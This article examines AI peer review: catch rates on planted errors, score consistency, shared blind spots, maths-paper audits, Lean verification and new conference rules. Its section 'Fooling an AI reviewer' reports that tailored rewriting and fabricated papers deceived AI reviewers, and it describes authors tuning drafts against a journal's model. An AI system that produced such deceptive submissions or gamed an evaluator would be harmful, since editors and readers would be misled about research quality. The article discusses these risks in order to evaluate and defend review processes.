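King and Worthington's AI reviews made fewer incorrect claims than the paid experts did, which looks better for AI than Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy. King and Worthington used a newer Claude model, which may explain the difference. But the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study knew the subject of each paper, so their ratings are better evidence of whether a criticism is right.

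The scientists spent 469 hours rating the criticisms, or nearly ten minutes on each. At that rate, an author who receives five AI criticisms needs about 50 minutes just to work out which are correct.

### 22,977 papers in a day

AAAI, a large AI conference, gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers submitted for its 2026 meeting, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work, and it critiqued its own draft review before finishing.

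AAAI's system produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 per paper. Aczel and colleagues estimate that a review by a US academic costs about $415. But the system replaced no human reviewers and gave no scores, so it added information for the people deciding without reducing their work.

Authors, reviewers and organisers who answered a survey rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more and contained more technical errors of their own. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among reviewers and organisers, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

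People chose whether to answer the survey and knew which reviews came from AI, so strong opinions about AI could have affected the results. The survey also covered a setting where authors could ignore the AI's comments, while journals usually require authors to answer every point. Li has seen an AI reviewer produce more than 30 points on one paper, and notes that no study has measured how AI reviews affect normal journal reviewing. If authors and editors had to deal with 30 points per paper, AI reviews could create a new backlog.

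### Planted errors

Biswas and colleagues measured their system's catch rate by having a language model insert 783 errors into published papers, one at a time. They compared the full system with a simpler one that prompted the same model once for a review.

| Type of error | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
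| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system found 64% of the planted errors, well above the roughly 30% of major errors that the *BMJ*'s human reviewers found, though the two studies planted different errors in different kinds of paper. The system may also find a smaller share of real errors. A language model generated the planted ones, so they include only mistakes that a language model can produce, and another model judged whether each review had found them.

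The choice of model matters a great deal. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one flaw in the methods or statistics of each of 200 papers from leading journals. The four models tested caught between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. When the models reviewed the original papers, 75.6% of their reviews recommended major revision or rejection, and the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%.

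A recommendation for major revision can be justified even for a good published paper, because good papers can still be improved. But if a model recommends major revision for every paper, an editor can't use its recommendations to identify which papers have problems.

Older models erred in the other direction, by accepting too many papers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly all of 137 papers submitted to a 2017 conference, and that the other two accepted about two-thirds. The conference accepted under 25% of its submissions. That comparison may exaggerate the models' leniency, because the 137 papers could have included a higher share of accepted papers than the conference's submissions as a whole. Still, an AI reviewer's verdict evidently depends heavily on which model is used.

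A checker that misses a third of errors can still be very useful if the alternative is no check. The imaginary fact-checking desk in the earlier example received 1,500 items a week, 75 of them with errors, and had 100 hours to check them. It caught six errors by checking items at random. Suppose a machine checks every item first and catches 64% of the errors, and the staff then spend half an hour on each item it flags and recognise every real error it points out.

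| Machine's false-alarm rate | Items flagged | Hours needed | Errors caught if the staff check every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62 | 31 | 48 |
| 10% | 191 | 95 | 48 |
| 30% | 476 | 238 | 48 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the desk barely keeps up and catches eight times as many errors as before. At 30%, it falls behind again. The false-alarm rate determines how much expert time a checker saves, but studies of AI reviewers focus mostly on catch rates. Biswas and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate for their planted-error test.

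### The same paper, ten times

An AI reviewer can also give different scores to the same paper. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 papers from the ICLR conference ten times each under identical conditions. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

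The 56.5% sounds worse than it is, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. If a model gives a paper its usual score with probability *p* each time, then

chance of ten identical scores ≈ *p*¹⁰

This equals 56.5% when *p* is about 94%. The real figure must vary between papers, but GPT-6 Sol probably gives the usual score in more than nine out of ten reviews. The ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5–100% of papers, depending on the model.

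A one-point difference in a review score can still decide whether a conference accepts a paper, but human reviewers are hardly more consistent than AI reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review about 10% of its submissions. Kim and colleagues note that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In the cardiology study, pairs of human reviewers agreed on whether to reject a manuscript 80% of the time, while an AI and a human reviewer agreed 87% of the time.

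*Style over Substance (2026)* measured score variation by having each model review ten papers ten times. This is a sensible first step, but even a perfectly consistent model could miss the same error on every run. Averaging several scores reduces random variation but doesn't correct that kind of error.

### Fooling an AI reviewer

Authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving their research. *Position*, a paper that opposes automated reviewing, found that rewriting a paper with a language model could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. In a test in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers designed to deceive them. That was the worst result among several set-ups, and no real conference accepted the papers. Even so, it shows that a favourable AI review is weak evidence when an author has tailored the paper to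 get one.

Good writing can sway human reviewers too, but an author can't ask a professor to score twenty drafts. Anyone who knows which model a journal uses can run each draft through it and keep revising until the score is high enough. Turner describes a partial defence suggested by King and Worthington. Authors would submit an AI review made with the journal's public prompt, along with a letter explaining where they disagree with it, and the editor would compare that review with a second one made with a secret prompt.

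Access to the files from the research process may help more. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites an audit of AI-run research in which some of the papers had hidden faults in their methods. Judgments based on the paper alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the files were available too. If the program that ran an experiment did something other than what the paper describes, reading the paper carefully won't reveal it.

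### Why more AI checkers may not help much

If one checker misses 40% of errors, a second that misses a different 40% at random reduces the share missed by both to 16%. Five such checkers would miss only 1%. In general,

share missed by all = (share missed by one)^(number of checkers)

Using several AI checkers works only if they miss errors independently of one another. AI checkers often learn from much the same text, and the model that wrote an error may have learned from that text too. If a false dissertation title is plausible enough for a model to write, the same model will probably accept it when checking, unless it looks the title up.

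Suppose each checker still misses 40% of errors, but 30% of all errors are of a kind that no checker can detect. The checkers' misses are independent only for the remaining 70%.

| Number of checkers | Missed if all misses are independent | Missed if 30% of errors are undetectable to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 30% |

The third, fourth and fifth checkers add almost nothing in the last column. They can even do harm, since five favourable reports look like strong evidence and an expert who sees them may decide not to check.

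Kim and colleagues' data show some of this overlap. When they paired a criticism from one reviewer with a criticism from another, the two made the same point in 21% of AI pairs and 3% of human pairs. The gap is partly due to the AI reviews being shorter, which made each shared point a larger share of the possible pairs. But another result also indicates overlap. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made. If three AI reviewers were independent, they should together have raised about 61%, but they raised 46%. Human reviewers wouldn't be fully independent either, because some problems are obvious to everyone.

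A human and an AI reviewer overlapped only slightly more than two human reviewers did, so pairing a person with a machine should catch more than pairing two machines. The person needs to form a view before reading the AI's review, or automation bias could lead them to miss the same errors the AI missed. Looking up a reference, running a program or finding a counterexample can also avoid shared blind spots, because these checks don't depend on a model's judgment.

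### An audit of mathematics papers

Mathematics is well suited to that last method because a single counterexample disproves a theorem. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for counterexamples. They had each counterexample verified and sorted by how serious the error was. Gehrunger reports the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

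| Worst problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| The literal wording fails, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Major errors appeared in 39 of the 656 earlier papers and two of the 137 later ones. At the old rate, about eight of the later papers would have had them, and chance alone would produce two or fewer only about 1% of the time. But the sample is small, so the true rate for the later papers could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is much stronger evidence that something changed.

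Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that authors had started to run their own AI checks and fix what they found. Many colleagues have told him that they do this and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. If he is right, this would be a success for machine checking, because errors that authors fix before posting never reach readers.

But the drop could also mean that errors have become harder for AI to find. Gehrunger raises this possibility because some recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may have more trouble finding faults in an AI-generated argument. The drop would then partly reflect shared blind spots rather than better papers. AI may also make fewer mistakes than people in some kinds of mathematics, or the later sample may have included more papers from fields where counterexamples are hard to find.

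The share of papers with at least one counterexample fell from 64% to 39%. In August and September, over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI, but even if AI had removed every problem from a quarter of the papers, the share would have fallen only to 48%. So either many more authors used AI than said so, or something else contributed.

Researchers could test these explanations by having mathematicians read a random sample of the later papers that passed. If serious errors were as common as in earlier papers that passed, the improvement would probably be real. If they were more common, the AI would be missing the newer errors. Researchers could also ask authors whether they had run an AI check, and compare the papers of those who had with the papers of those who hadn't.

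The audit can't give the total number of flawed papers in either period, because a theorem can be true even though its proof is wrong, and then no counterexample exists. To find that kind of error, a person or a machine has to check the proof itself.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Its kernel, a fairly small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms or something already proved. How fluent or plausible an argument sounds doesn't affect the result, and the check is the same whether the proof was written by a student, a professor or an AI.

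Unlike an AI reviewer, which can read an ordinary paper but may miss a mistake, Lean can check only proofs written in formal code. Once it accepts a complete proof, nobody needs to check the steps again. An author can leave a gap with a placeholder or an unproved assumption, but Lean can list the ones a theorem depends on, so these gaps are quick to find.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a bank account never goes below zero, and writes

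balance − withdrawal ≥ 0

with both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean will accept a proof that this is always true, even for a withdrawal of 50 from a balance of 20. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 20 − 50 equals 0. The proof is perfectly correct, but it says nothing about whether the bank would let someone overdraw the account.

A theorem can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other. No object can then satisfy them, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about objects that meet those conditions. A specialist who reads the conditions may notice the contradiction, but someone who sees only that Lean accepted the proof will not.

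Checking the statement usually takes far less time than checking the proof, because the expert may have to read only a page of definitions instead of thousands of lines of proof. But the expert needs to know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to catch a mistranslation, and relatively few people do.

Lean also can't be used to tell whether a result matters. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests whether AI systems can prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Lean checks whether the answers are correct, but Bloom, a mathematician, picked the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) on a budget of $300 per problem.

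### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

An unreleased OpenAI model soon produced far more mathematics than that. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

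The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean in mathematics, reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. That is about 325 manuscripts, leaving about 400 whose arguments someone has to check in another way. At six hours per review, reviewing each of these once would take about 2,400 hours. A difficult proof can take a specialist several days, so the total would probably be much higher.

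For the 325 manuscripts with code, experts mainly have to confirm that the formal statements match the claims in the text and that the code covers the whole result. A long, difficult proof in Lean may therefore take less expert time to check than a short one in ordinary prose.

A sign error, such as a plus where a minus belongs, is easy to make and can ruin pages of argument. Lean would reject a proof step with the wrong sign, but it could accept a proof of a theorem whose statement had the wrong sign. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that includes only errors found within a day, so the rate for the whole collection is at least that high. The quick withdrawal was still a good outcome, because few mathematicians can have built on the results by then.

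### Proofs that outrun understanding

Mathematicians use proofs to learn why something is true, which helps them notice when a later claim doesn't fit. If they accept proofs that nobody understands only because a machine has checked them, they may become worse at recognising a mistranslated theorem or judging which results deserve attention, even if the proofs are correct.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, the conference changed its rules for 2027. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

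The rules move some of the work of checking back to authors, as ICLR's limits on submissions do. Recording an explanation takes an author a few hours at most if they understand the proof, and much longer if they first have to learn it. Publishing the names gives authors a reason not to submit work they can't defend. But the rules have not kept submissions down. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, roughly twice as many as in earlier years, though there might have been more without the limit.

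A video is evidence only that an author understands the argument, and a Lean proof only that the argument is correct. If a paper had both, reviewers would mainly have to compare the formal statement with the claim and decide how much the result matters. An author could still read out an explanation written by AI. Follow-up questions are harder to prepare for, and a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to ask them. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that the group urges committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.
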